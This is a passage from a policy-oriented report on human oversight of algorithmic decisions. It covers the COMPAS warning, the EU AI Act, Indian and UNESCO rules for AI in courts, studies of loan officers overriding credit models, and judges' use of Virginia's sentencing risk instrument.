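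Which standard matters more depends on how the court uses the score. A judge deciding whom to release needs a label that indicates the same risk for everyone, or she will misjudge how dangerous some people are. An offender who would not have reoffended has more reason to care about the chance of being wrongly labeled high risk, especially if the label could put him in prison. If it only gets him a place in a treatment program, the same error does much less harm.

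Wisconsin's warning gives a judge little help with these problems. She cannot lawfully sentence a Black offender differently because of his race, so she cannot subtract a point from his score for that reason. If COMPAS were equally reliable for Black and white offenders, subtracting a point would also make her estimate of his risk less accurate. A legislature or court administration could choose a different instrument, raise the cutoff for everyone or limit the consequences of a high score. An individual judge can do little more than give the score less weight in every case.

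### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk when police, prosecutors or the authorities that carry out criminal penalties use them to assess whether someone will offend or reoffend. A score that a probation service prepares for a sentencing judge would probably fall into this category, if the instrument counts as AI. AI systems are also high-risk when courts use them to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. Software that only anonymizes judgments or handles other administrative tasks is not classed as high-risk.

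Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that assess the risk of someone committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. A score that used only an offender's age, family and neighborhood would therefore be hard to defend. It would be more likely to be lawful if a probation officer combined it with proven convictions and her own assessment, though it would still count as high-risk under the Act.

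Once the postponed high-risk rules apply, developers will have to tell users how accurate a system is and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. A European judge should therefore receive some of the figures that Wisconsin's warning lacks, but the Act doesn't require developers to publish their formulas.

According to the Act's preamble, AI may support judges but not replace them, and "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A preamble helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create a separate duty, and this one doesn't specify how much the judge must do. The duty of human oversight in Article 14 is more concrete, but it mainly concerns how the developer builds the system. The Act has no equivalent of the Wisconsin court's rule that a score cannot determine the length of a sentence, so a European defendant would have to find that protection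 in national law.

### Rules for AI that drafts text

A generative AI system could summarize a pre-sentence report, find earlier cases or draft the judge's reasons. These uses create problems that the *Loomis* warning doesn't address. The system can invent a legal precedent or leave out the fact that should decide the sentence, whereas COMPAS always produces a score from a fixed set of questions.

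Indian courts have already dealt with invented cases. Mint's *What do the Supreme Court’s draft AI rules mean* reports that in February 2025 a tax tribunal in Bengaluru withdrew an order that cited nonexistent precedents. Mondaq's *Use Of Artificial Intelligence (AI) In Courts* reports that in another case the Supreme Court of India called a trial court's reliance on fabricated precedents "misconduct" rather than a mere error in its decision.

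UNESCO's *Guidelines for the use of AI systems in courts and tribunals* (2025), released that December, offer principles and safeguards meant to keep justice led by people. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* describes 15 principles, with recommendations for court systems and individual judges. The principles include human oversight, transparency, security and auditability, meaning that someone can later check what a system did. OlarteMoure's *Unesco sets the global standard for AI use in the judiciary*, a law firm's summary, reports that 44 percent of surveyed judicial staff already used AI tools but only 9 percent had received training. The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice adopted *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) the same month.

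UNESCO's guidelines allow a judge to use AI to support her own judgment but not to replace it. The guidelines have no legal force, so a judge who ignores them breaks no rule unless her own country has adopted similar rules. UNESCO hopes countries will use them as a basis for national standards.

India's draft rules are much more detailed. The Supreme Court of India's AI Committee, which Justice P.S. Narasimha chairs, published the *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) for public comment on 3 June. They don't yet bind anyone, and they are neither a court judgment nor an act of parliament. According to the Indian Express' *Inside SC’s proposed regulations for AI use in courts*, they take effect in the Supreme Court only when the Chief Justice of India brings them into force, and in each High Court and the courts below it only when that High Court's chief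 justice does. Different states could therefore start at different times. The Chief Justice of India, Surya Kant, still called them draft regulations in a speech on 1 October, according to ETV Bharat's *AI May Support Judicial Process, But Can Never Replace Judges* (2026).

The draft favors using AI for many tasks. With written approval and human supervision, courts could use it for legal research, translation, transcription and document summaries. An official who refused to allow an AI tool would have to record the reasons. But the draft absolutely prohibits AI risk scoring, including for flight risk, reoffending, bail and witness credibility. It also prohibits using AI to predict how an accused person will behave. Using a chatbot to describe an offender as "likely to steal again" would break this rule, even if it gave no number.

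These draft rules would bar Indian courts from using an instrument like COMPAS, even with a warning attached. The ban might not cover a paper worksheet like Virginia's, because the draft defines risk scoring as something an AI system does. Judges would also still make predictions. When deciding on bail, they would have to consider whether the accused might flee, without a score that anyone could test.

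The ban on scores still allows some uses of AI at sentencing. Under the draft, an AI system's output on a sentencing question is advisory and the judge must evaluate it independently, so a judge might be able to ask an approved system to summarize the evidence of hardship or find sentences in similar cases. Another provision bans any "opaque, or unexplainable" AI system that may materially affect someone's liberty. Read strictly, this could prevent courts from using most current text generators even to summarize a criminal file, because the explanations these systems give on request don't necessarily describe how they produced the text. The committee would need to clarify how this ban fits with its permission to use AI for summaries and research.

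Under India's national draft, judges would have to take reasonable care to verify AI output before using it, and could not excuse a bad decision by blaming the system. But the responsible officer could skip verification by recording the reasons in writing. This exception is risky for legal research, because an invented precedent may look just like a real one. If a document cites 25 cases and one is invented, checking five at random has only a one in five chance of finding it. The Kerala High Court's 2025 policy goes further. According to Mondaq, it bans generative AI in drafting judgments and requires a person to countersign every AI output.

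Judges in England and Wales work under looser guidance, which their judiciary updated in October 2025. It describes AI as potentially useful for summarizing text and administrative work, but advises against using it for legal analysis or for research the judge cannot verify independently. Judges must not enter confidential information into a public chatbot. They must check information from an AI tool before relying on it, and they remain personally responsible for whatever they issue in their name. Sir Colin Birss's 2026 statement takes the same approach.

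English judges generally don't have to disclose how they used AI to prepare a judgment. The Indian draft would require a court to tell the parties when AI had materially assisted it. Disclosure matters at sentencing because the defense may notice an omission that the judge would miss. Suppose a system condenses a 40-page pre-sentence report into two pages and leaves out that the offender acted under threats from a gang. Every sentence in the summary could be accurate, so the judge would find the omission only by reading the full report. A defense lawyer who knew the judge had worked from a summary could ask to see it and point out what was missing.

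## Do loan officers correct the model's mistakes?

Loan officers can improve on a credit model when they have information about a borrower that the model lacks. In two studies of real lending, lenders did somewhat better on average when their staff could depart from the model's advice, although one result depends heavily on how the researchers estimated what the lender would have earned using the model alone. In an experiment that gave bank employees only the information the model had, most would have earned more by following the model's advice.

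All these people had a model's advice when they made their decisions. None was reviewing a refusal at a consumer's request under European or Colorado law, so the results are only indirect evidence about how well the right to a review works under those laws.

### A slider for adjusting credit

A supplier that delivers goods to another business and lets it pay later is making a loan, known as trade credit. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a randomized experiment with 428 of these suppliers, all of which used Credit2B, a credit-scoring platform that pools suppliers' payment records with other data. Its machine-learning model, a neural network, predicts whether each customer will pay on time. The supplier sees a score from 0 to 100 and a recommended credit line, which is the most it should let the customer owe.

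Suppliers typically included Credit2B's report in the paperwork for approving a loan, and many limited how far their staff could depart from it. The few suppliers who replied to a survey before the experiment rated the scores 7.2 out of 10 on average. One found the scores excellent for well-established companies but too cautious about certain clients the respondent had come to know.

On 30 November 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers a slider. It started at the recommended credit line, and the supplier could move it up or down for any customer, which also changed the figure in the report. An email told these suppliers to use the slider if they had private information about a customer. The other suppliers saw no change, and neither group knew about the experiment. Because the assignment was random, later differences between the groups probably came from the slider rather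 than from something else, such as better-trained staff.

Credit2B didn't store the slider's movements, so Costello and colleagues compared what customers owed with what the model recommended. Before the experiment, the average gap in both groups was about half of the recommended credit line. The gap then grew more among suppliers with the slider than among the others, and the difference was 18 percent of the recommended line. For a recommended line of $100,000, that is an extra $18,000 above or below the line.

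The suppliers with the slider didn't measurably increase their total lending. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and they moved credit toward customers with lower scores. This can reduce late payments if the supplier picks the right customers. Suppose a supplier lends $50,000 each to a bakery and a furniture shop, and the bakery will pay 10 percent of its debt late and the furniture shop 20 percent. Moving $20,000 of credit from the furniture shop to the bakery would reduce late payments by $2,000 without increasing total lending.

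### When the slider helped

Costello and colleagues measured results in January and February 2019. They counted a payment as late if a customer was on time one month and up to 30 days behind the next. They also used credit scores from Experian, a credit bureau whose scores don't draw on Credit2B's lending data. The table shows how results changed for suppliers with the slider, compared with the other suppliers.

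| Customers | Late payment | Average Experian score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13% lower | 2.8 points higher |
| Private companies without social media accounts | 18% lower | 3.9 points higher |
| Private companies with social media accounts | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Publicly traded companies | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Companies that borrow from many suppliers | 25% higher (weak evidence) | no clear difference |

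The slider therefore helped most with companies that publish little about themselves. Suppliers sometimes know things about these customers that no database contains. One supplier noted a rumor that a company had lost its largest customer. Another supplier wrote that a company had closed a store but expected to reopen within months, and was paying its most important suppliers first. Suppliers had written at least one such comment in the previous year on 18 percent of the customers for whom they departed furthest from the model, compared with 6 percent of the rest.

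Costello and colleagues suggest that the model did as well for companies with social media accounts because it could already use information of this kind. That is plausible, but companies without accounts may differ in other ways, such as being smaller. They also didn't register in advance which groups they would compare, which increases the chance that a difference is a coincidence. They later had an algorithm search for the groups in which the slider changed lending most, and it picked out similar companies. This supports their account of where suppliers departed from the model, but it doesn't test where departing from it led to better decisions.

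Suppliers with the slider were worse at avoiding risk when they competed for a customer. These customers were more likely to end up with a collection agency, and their scores on Credit2B's own scale fell by 1.2 points relative to the other group. The suppliers may have accepted the risk to win business. Their total orders rose 68 percent more than other suppliers' did, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from about 4 percent to more than a tripling. The order figures also cover each supplier's whole business, so they can't show whether the contested customers placed the extra orders.

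Suppliers without the slider could already depart from the model and often did, so the experiment compares more discretion with less and doesn't show how the model would have performed alone. It also lasted only two months after the suppliers adjusted their lending, too short to show how many customers eventually failed to pay. Suppliers with the slider might have chased certain customers harder for payment, which could also have improved the results. Costello and colleagues asked some of these suppliers about changes in staffing and working hours, and none of the seven replies suggested any.

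Trade credit is also a favorable setting for human judgment, because a supplier may visit a customer's premises and see its orders change from week to week, while a bank analyst may know an applicant only from a file. The results are encouraging for a bank that lends to a local business it has known for years, but they are weaker evidence for an online lender reviewing a stranger's application for a car loan.

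### Officers and AI at a Chinese lender

A lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang has used three ways of deciding on loans to small businesses. Loan officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system made them from 2021 until mid-2023. The company then hired experienced officers to make the final decision with the AI's advice. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24 percent, so it could no longer cover high risks by charging more. Competition had also led it to lend to a wider range of businesses, some of which were harder to judge from data.

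In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 18,490 loans that 24 of these officers approved in 2024. The AI system uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. It suggests terms even when it recommends refusing the loan. The company assigns each application to an officer at random, and the officer usually talks to the applicant online for about 30 minutes before deciding.

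| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit offered | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Annual interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Length of credit line | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan (actual) |

Chen and colleagues estimate that the officers earned the lender 1,044 yuan more per loan than the AI would have, a gain of 8.6 percent. But the officers reduced profit on about 43 percent of the loans. Profit here is borrowers' payments minus the amount lent, adjusted for how long the money was tied up, and it doesn't account for the officers' salaries.

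The gain came mainly from lending more. The officers offered 27 percent more credit than the AI recommended, but profit rose by only 8.6 percent. Dividing average profit by average credit gives about 8.1 yuan per 100 for the officers and 9.5 for the AI. Offering more credit could still have been the right decision if the lender had spare money, but if its funds were limited, it might have done better by following the AI and lending the rest to other businesses.

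### What the AI would have earned

The lender approves a credit line, and the borrower decides how much of it to use. The lender never learned what would have happened on the AI's terms, so Chen and colleagues had to make assumptions. The most important is that a borrower offered half as much credit would have used half as much.

In Chen and colleagues' worked example, the AI recommended a credit line of 100,000 yuan at 15.8 percent, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8 percent. The borrower used 100,000, and the lender made 5,933 yuan. Because the AI's limit was half as high, Chen and colleagues assume the borrower would have used only 50,000 under it, which would have earned the lender 3,491 yuan. The officer's change therefore appears to have earned the lender an extra 2,442 yuan.

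But the AI's limit would have covered everything this borrower used. If the borrower had still taken 100,000 yuan at the AI's higher rate, the estimated profit would double to about 6,982 yuan, and the officer's decision would have cost the lender about 1,049 yuan. Whether the officer helped depends on how much the borrower would have used of the smaller credit line, which nobody observed.

Chen and colleagues defend their assumption by showing that borrowers with larger limits used more credit, in almost the same proportion. This is some support, but officers may have given larger limits to people who needed more money anyway. A borrower who needs 100,000 yuan for a delivery van won't necessarily borrow half as much if the limit is halved.

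The estimate also makes the AI's refusals hard to judge. About 61 percent of the approved loans, or roughly 11,300, went to applicants the AI had recommended refusing. Chen and colleagues assume that the lender would instead have lent the AI's suggested amount to somebody else, at the previous month's average interest rate. They also assume that this replacement borrower would have repaid exactly as well as the person the officer approved. The estimate therefore doesn't credit the AI for refusing bad borrowers or the officer for spotting good ones.

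When Chen and colleagues accounted for differences in loan amount, rate and length, overriding a refusal had no measurable effect of its own on profit. This result is unsurprising given the assumption about replacement borrowers, and it doesn't show that the officers' judgment about whom to approve was worthless.

The repayment records are more direct evidence. Very few borrowers in the sample failed to repay, so the AI must have recommended refusing thousands of people who eventually repaid. This suggests that officers found many good borrowers among its refusals. However, about 16 percent of the loans fell more than ten days behind at some point, and the lender has forceful ways of recovering money. It may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates to shame the borrower into paying, and Chinese law doesn't allow personal bankruptcy. A loan recovered this way may be profitable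 for the lender even if it was a mistake for the borrower.

### What studying only approved loans leaves unknown

A Chinese privacy law bars the company from keeping information about applicants it refuses, so Chen and colleagues have no data on them. They argue that this doesn't affect their comparison. According to the company, officers rarely refuse somebody the AI would approve, so both the AI and the officer refused nearly all the missing applicants. When an officer agrees with the AI, the officer doesn't change the profit.

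The argument depends on the company being right about how rare those refusals are. If officers refused 500 applicants whom the AI would have approved, and each would have earned the lender 12,000 yuan, the lost profit would be 6 million yuan, compared with a total estimated gain of about 19 million on the approved loans. If most of the 500 would instead have defaulted, refusing them would have saved money, and the study would understate the officers' contribution.

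The missing data also make it impossible to tell how selective the officers were. If the AI recommended refusing 15,000 applicants, approving 11,300 of them would mean the officers overrode most of its refusals. If it recommended refusing 100,000, the same number would mean they picked out about one in nine. The second case would show much more skill if the people they picked repaid far more often than the rest would have, but nobody knows how the rest would have repaid.

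A lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and record whether they repay. This would show how often the AI and the loan officers wrongly refuse people, which data on approved borrowers can't show. But the lender would lose money if many defaulted, and some borrowers could be left with debts they couldn't pay.

The sample also excludes 6,791 loans that had not yet fully come due, nearly a quarter of those the company approved in 2024. If slower or longer loans turned out worse than the others, the results would be too favorable to the officers, who tended to lend for longer.

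### When officers add profit and when they lose it

Chen and colleagues' comparisons between officers' decisions are more reliable, because errors in estimating the AI's profit should partly cancel out. They used the officers' written comments to identify facts that the AI probably didn't have. An officer's contribution to profit was higher by about 0.46 percent of the amount lent when the comments mentioned that the borrower's family would help, by 0.44 percent when they explained a lawsuit or an unusual movement of cash, and by 0.22 percent when an existing client or acquaintance had recommended the borrower.

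One officer noted that a borrower's debts had grown because of renovations to the family home that were now finished. A model given only the rising debt may treat it as a sign of trouble. However, a comment about family support was associated with only about 460 yuan more profit on a loan of 100,000 yuan.

Coming from the same province as the borrower had a larger effect in the opposite direction, lowering the officer's contribution by about 1 percent of the amount lent, or 1,000 yuan on a loan of 100,000. Chen and colleagues think officers were more lenient with borrowers from their own province. Officers who had fallen behind the usual number of approvals also did worse, by 0.7 percent. The company displayed everyone's progress on a large screen in the meeting room, which may have encouraged officers to approve loans quickly.

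The largest loss, almost 1.5 percent, occurred when borrowers already had loans from other institutions. Officers also did worse when they asked for documents the AI had already processed, during the busiest hours of the day, and around public holidays. Chen and colleagues attribute the first two results to algorithm aversion and the others to fatigue. The data fit these explanations but don't establish them, because a borrower with several debts is harder for anyone to assess, and an officer may request a bank statement because something in the conversation sounded wrong.

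In July 2024, the lender began to base half of each officer's evaluation on how many recent loans had defaulted. Evaluations had previously depended mainly on the number of loans approved. After the change, comments about family support were associated with a larger gain in profit, and the loss associated with a shared home province became too small to distinguish from zero. But the losses associated with other debts and busy hours grew. The company separated its sales and loan departments at about the same time, so the new evaluation may not explain all these changes.

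All twelve factors together explain only about 3 percent of the variation in the officers' contribution. A bank that knew an officer was tired or shared a hometown with the borrower would still have little idea whether that decision would make or lose money.

### Officers compared with a model working alone

Other researchers have compared officers with models directly. Chen and colleagues describe a 2025 study of car loans by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, in which a model outperformed human underwriters at deciding whether to lend and on what terms. The human underwriters had an incentive to win customers by pricing loans too low, and they were worse at processing the data in complicated applications. A 2022 study by Liu found that a machine-learning model also outperformed the officers of a Chinese small-business lender, who used fewer of the available facts and gave too much weight to the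 most noticeable ones.

These results are consistent with the gains in the slider experiment, because an officer who is worse than a model at weighing 50 numbers can still know one important fact that the model lacks. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 borrowers correctly and an officer working alone classifies 80 correctly. If she changes the model's decision only for four borrowers about whom she has good private information, and is right about three of them, the total rises to 92, whereas it falls to 80 if she uses her own judgment in all 100 cases.

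The car-loan study also shows why a lender should choose carefully which decisions to leave to people. An officer might correctly recognize that a borrower is safe but offer far too low an interest rate because another lender is competing for the business. The lender could let its officers approve borrowers and have the model set the rates.

Neither of the two studies of officers with model advice tested a sudden economic shock. The slider experiment ended in February 2019, a year before the pandemic, and the Chinese loans date from 2024. If the government suddenly closed restaurants, a model trained on earlier borrowers could misjudge the whole industry. An officer would notice the closures immediately, but she might overreact and refuse restaurants that had enough savings to survive. Average results from calmer periods can't show which effect would be larger.

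### Fair and discriminatory advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe an experiment with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, 705 in banking and 706 in human resources.

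The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. In the lending version, each applicant borrowed 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30, and invested it in a project that always returned 300. The applicant could then send any amount back to the lender, including nothing. On average, applicants returned 108 units.

The bank employees later saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to. They knew the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, which measured motivation and self-confidence. Each employee received whatever one of the chosen applicants had sent back. The human resources professionals made similar choices, but their pay depended on how many sums their chosen applicant had solved in five minutes.

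The researchers randomly assigned each professional to one of three groups. Among the bank employees, 225 decided alone, 239 saw advice from a "fair" system and 241 saw advice from a "generic" one. The fair system ignored gender and nationality, while the generic system used both and strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

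### Largely ignored, but equally influential

The professionals followed the fair and the generic system about equally, and neither very much. Accounts of the results can therefore seem to contradict each other. In one account, the professionals largely ignored the advice. According to the project's official report, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, they were equally likely to follow either system.

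Even when a system graded one applicant two points higher than the other, participants chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from choosing at random. This figure and the results below on gender and nationality combine the two professions.

Following either system would have been the best strategy for most participants in both professions. Because they rarely did so, the groups with advice earned no more than the group without it. The bank employees received €4.40 on average. The average applicant's repayment of 108 units was worth about €4.64, so the employees apparently did no better than if they had lent at random. The comparison is rough because each employee's payment depended on only one choice and some applicants may have appeared more often than others.

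Even weak advice affected whom the professionals chose. Without advice, they favored women over men with similar characteristics. This preference disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the generic system. The generic system also led them to choose Italians less often. Gaudeul and colleagues found that the fair system did not reduce nationality bias.

A small influence can have this effect if it always points the same way. Suppose bank employees choose between a man and a woman in 1,000 evenly matched pairs and pick the woman 520 times without advice. If a system recommends the man in every pair and changes only 50 of their decisions, they will pick the woman 470 times. Their bias will then favor men, even though they ignored the system in most cases.

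Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that participants followed the generic system more when its preferences matched their own. This is weaker evidence of deliberate selection than it sounds, because an employee who prefers German applicants will often agree with a system that favors Germans even if she never looks at its advice. The researchers found that participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much when they had the fair system as when they had the generic system or no advice, so their biases persisted with the fair system but didn't get stronger.

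### What the bank employees didn't have

Bank employees in the experiment could see only the facts that the model used. They could not ask an applicant about a missed payment or learn that a relative would help, so they lacked the main advantage that officers had in the slider experiment and at the Chinese lender. The experiment is a good test of whether people notice and resist a discriminatory pattern, but it reveals little about whether they can use better information to correct a model.

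The decision was also simpler than a real lending decision, because employees had to choose one of two applicants, while a bank can approve or refuse both. An applicant who returned nothing broke no contract and did no harm to his credit record, so the experiment measured generosity or trustworthiness more than the ability to repay. The employees had little money at stake and didn't learn how their choices turned out.

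Gaudeul and colleagues then interviewed 13 of the participants and held workshops with them. These professionals thought they were better than AI at judging individual circumstances, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override it. They also tended to put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how most bank employees behave, but their responses suggest that a reviewer who notices discrimination might still approve it if she thinks her bank wants her to.

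### Profit, accuracy and equal treatment

An officer can increase a lender's profit without predicting repayment any better. Suppose a lender with aggressive debt collectors earns 13,000 yuan from a borrower who pays on time and loses only 2,000 yuan on one who falls badly behind. Under the lending rule described earlier, the lender should approve anyone with less than about an 87 percent chance of falling badly behind. An officer who approved nearly everybody would look successful, even if she couldn't tell good borrowers from bad ones.

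Conversely, a supplier might expect a customer to pay late but still give it more credit because the customer would otherwise buy from a competitor. If the delay costs $300 and the order earns $2,000, the supplier has made a good business decision, even though it would count as an error if judged by late payments. This could explain why the suppliers with the slider did worse with contested customers but still received more orders.

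A more accurate system can also treat people less equally. In the Joint Research Centre's lending experiment, the generic system, which was discriminatory, classified 92 percent of applicants correctly, compared with 85 percent for the fair one. Both figures may be too high because the researchers didn't test the systems on a separate group of applicants. Predicting that everyone would fall outside the top 30 percent would also have been right 70 percent of the time. But if the difference is real, an employee who wanted only to pick the people most likely to send money back would have had a reason to use the generic system. In real lending, the law can require a lender to give up some accuracy to avoid treating people worse because of their gender or nationality.

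The slider experiment can't show whether discretion made lending more or less equal between groups of people, because the borrowers were companies and the researchers didn't compare their owners. The results from the Chinese lender are more relevant. They suggest that some officers gave better terms to borrowers from their own home province, and this became visible because it reduced profit.

Favoritism that costs the lender nothing wouldn't show up in this way. Suppose 200 applicants all have the same risk, half of them come from the officer's home province, and the bank has enough money for 100 loans. If the officer gives 80 loans to people from home and 20 to the others, the bank can expect the same profit as from a 50-50 split. Applicants from elsewhere would be a quarter as likely to get a loan as those from home, and the bank would have to compare the two groups' approval rates to notice.

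## What do judges do with a risk score at sentencing?

Virginia judges follow the recommendations of their risk assessment instrument selectively, while Pennsylvania judges have mostly ignored theirs. Virginia's legislature wanted to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, but after the instrument's statewide launch in 2002, judges locked up eligible offenders about as often as before. Pennsylvania took almost ten years to produce its instrument, and some judges there didn't know it existed.

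### The box on Virginia's cover sheet

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared sentences in Virginia before and after the state launched its risk assessment tool. They found that judges responded to the tool but systematically departed from its recommendations, and that it produced no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

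The instrument that Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied in their working paper had more items than today's larceny worksheet. It also gave points for employment and marital status, which the state's sentencing commission later removed. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more earlier adult incarcerations added only 9.

If an offender's total is below the cutoff, the worksheet's cover page has a checked box next to the words "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", so the judge doesn't need to look at the points. A judge who wants the score can find it further back, but it only ranks offenders and doesn't give a probability of reoffending. If the guidelines recommend more than a year in prison, the alternative can be probation or a shorter term in a local jail. For someone facing a year or less in jail, the alternative is no incarceration.

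The commission treats both the alternative and the original prison term as complying with the guidelines, so a judge who disregards the box and imprisons a low-risk offender within the usual range doesn't have to explain why.

Prosecutors also influence some sentences that appear to be the judge's choice. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and the prosecution and defense often agree on a sentence that the judge then approves. Nobody completed the worksheet in about 30 percent of the cases that seemed eligible, and commission staff told Stevenson and Doleac that this was more likely when the lawyers had already agreed on a sentence.

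### Offenders on either side of the cutoff

An offender who scores just below the cutoff is much like one who scores just above it, but only the first gets a recommendation for an alternative. If their sentences differ sharply, the recommendation is probably the reason. This method, called regression discontinuity, works as long as nobody adjusts the answers to push an offender under the cutoff. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign of such adjustment. Offenders just above and just below the cutoff had similar ages, criminal records and recommended sentences.

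Offenders just above the cutoff received sentences about 1.75 months longer than those just below it, according to the *Online Appendix* to the published article (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023). The average sentence was just under 11 months. The estimate is imprecise, and the true difference could plausibly be anything from a week to more than three months. In the 2019 working paper, offenders just below the cutoff were also 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison.

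The instrument also affected offenders further from the cutoff. Judges gave longer sentences to riskier offenders before 2002, and this relationship became about a quarter stronger afterward. But judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations for an alternative (44 percent in the working paper).

### Why incarceration didn't fall

To measure the instrument's overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible offenders with people convicted of felonies that the instrument didn't cover. If incarceration fell by three percentage points among eligible offenders and two among the others, they would attribute only the extra point to the instrument. This method, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the instrument. The data cover about 65,000 cases from two years before the launch to two years after.

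| Outcome for eligible offenders | Estimated change | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to jail or prison | 1.0 point higher | 0.7 lower to 2.7 higher |
| Length of sentence | 4% longer | 0.4% shorter to 9% longer |
| New felony conviction within three years | 0.8 points higher | 0.3 lower to 1.9 higher |

All three ranges include zero, so the instrument may have had no effect on any of these outcomes. But the ranges, calculated from the published standard errors, are narrow enough to rule out both a reduction in incarceration close to the one the legislature wanted and a meaningful fall in reoffending.

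This is consistent with the results at the cutoff if judges also responded when the box was blank, as Stevenson and Doleac infer in the working paper. The instrument could only recommend leniency, and judges gave shorter sentences to people who received the recommendation. But while sentences fell by about 7 percent for the fifth of offenders with the lowest predicted scores, they rose by about 10 percent for the fifth with the highest. Suppose judges spare six people from prison because the box is checked, and imprison six others, whom they would have put on probation, because it is blank. The prison population stays the same, but judges have treated a blank box as a reason for prison, which the legislature never asked them to do.

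Virginia's separate instrument for sex offenders had a similar unintended effect. It could only recommend harsher treatment, by raising the top of the guideline range by 50, 100 or 300 percent for riskier offenders. Stevenson and Doleac report in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing* that sentences rose sharply for sexual assault but fell for rape. In the 2019 working paper, they suggested that a low score protects judges from political criticism. Several judges had told them that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge than imprisoning someone who wouldn't have. Virginia's judges need the legislature to reappoint them every eight years, so a judge may welcome a document that supports a lenient sentence.

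### Why reoffending didn't fall

Judges could reduce crime without changing the number of people in prison by imprisoning riskier people and releasing safer ones. Virginia's judges moved in this direction, but reoffending didn't fall. Stevenson and Doleac's working paper reported a small, statistically significant rise of about one percentage point. The corresponding estimate in the published version's appendix is 0.8 points and is not statistically significant. When they counted the three years from release instead of from sentencing, new convictions rose by a statistically significant 1.6 points, but new felony charges showed no clear change. These results are weak evidence that the instrument increased reoffending, and none of them suggests a reduction.

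In the working paper, Stevenson and Doleac compared people on either side of the cutoff and found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. This doesn't fit one possible explanation, that prison makes people more likely to reoffend, which would cancel the benefit of locking up riskier offenders.

The score also predicts reoffending poorly. Its AUC was 0.58, only slightly better than chance (0.5). Stevenson and Doleac's machine-learning model, which used many more facts about each offender, reached only 0.59. They think both values are low partly because the instrument covers only people convicted of fairly minor, nonviolent offenses, who are hard to tell apart. A judge who already knew an offender's age and record may have learned little from the score.

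### Leniency toward young offenders

Judges also had reasons to disregard part of what the score measured. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders who had the same risk score, recommended sentence and judge. Those under 23 received sentences about 23 percent shorter than older offenders.

The gap hardly changed when Stevenson and Doleac also accounted for the risk predicted by their own, more detailed model. This makes it less likely that judges were lenient because they could see that these young people were safer than their scores suggested. Judges may still have noticed something that neither model recorded, such as a supportive family, but they have also long been lenient toward the young for reasons unrelated to prediction.

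Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, explain that an offender's youth can be a reason for either a longer or a shorter sentence. Young people are more likely to commit crimes, which favors a longer sentence if its purpose is to prevent crime. They are also less mature and therefore less to blame, which favors a shorter one. A judge can weigh the two only if she knows how much the score depends on age. Under Virginia's point system, a 20-year-old who has never been to prison gets more points for his age than a 45-year-old gets for five earlier incarcerations. A judge who reads the total as a measure of how bad an offender is could punish the 20-year-old more harshly because of his youth.

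Many judges may not know the risk assessment instrument well. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) cites a survey in which only 29 percent of Virginia judges were "very familiar" with the instrument, while 22 percent were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar.

The risk worksheet that judges began seeing in 2002 counted youth against an offender. Judges offset part of this effect by being lenient toward young offenders, but the instrument still left young offenders worse off relative to older ones. Their chance of incarceration rose by about four percentage points more than that of older offenders, and their sentences lengthened by about 12 percent more.

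### Race

Black offenders received sentences about 13 percent longer than others with the same score, recommended sentence and judge. The gap remained when Stevenson and Doleac again accounted for the risk predicted by their own model, which could use race, so higher predicted risk doesn't explain it. The comparison can't show whether the gap came from judges, from prosecutors' plea offers or from details of the crimes that the records omit.

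Judges were more likely to follow a recommendation for leniency when the offender was white, according to an intermediate version of the study, whose abstract appears in the AI Incident Database's *Virginia Courts’ Algorithmic Recidivism Risk Assessment Failed to Lower Incarceration Rates*. It also reports that sentencing in Virginia was already racially unequal and that the instrument neither widened nor narrowed the differences. The published version's appendix also shows no clear change, but the estimates are so imprecise that the study could have missed an increase of as much as 14 percent in Black offenders' sentences relative to others'.

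The 2019 working paper reported a clearer effect in courts where judges responded most strongly to the low-risk label. Racial disparities in those courts increased after the launch, partly because Black offenders had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient toward white offenders with the same scores. The abstract of the published article doesn't mention this result.

### If judges had followed every recommendation

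Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the instrument. The results depend on how they define an "alternative" to prison and how they treat offenders above the cutoff. The appendix gives four versions as checks on the main simulation.

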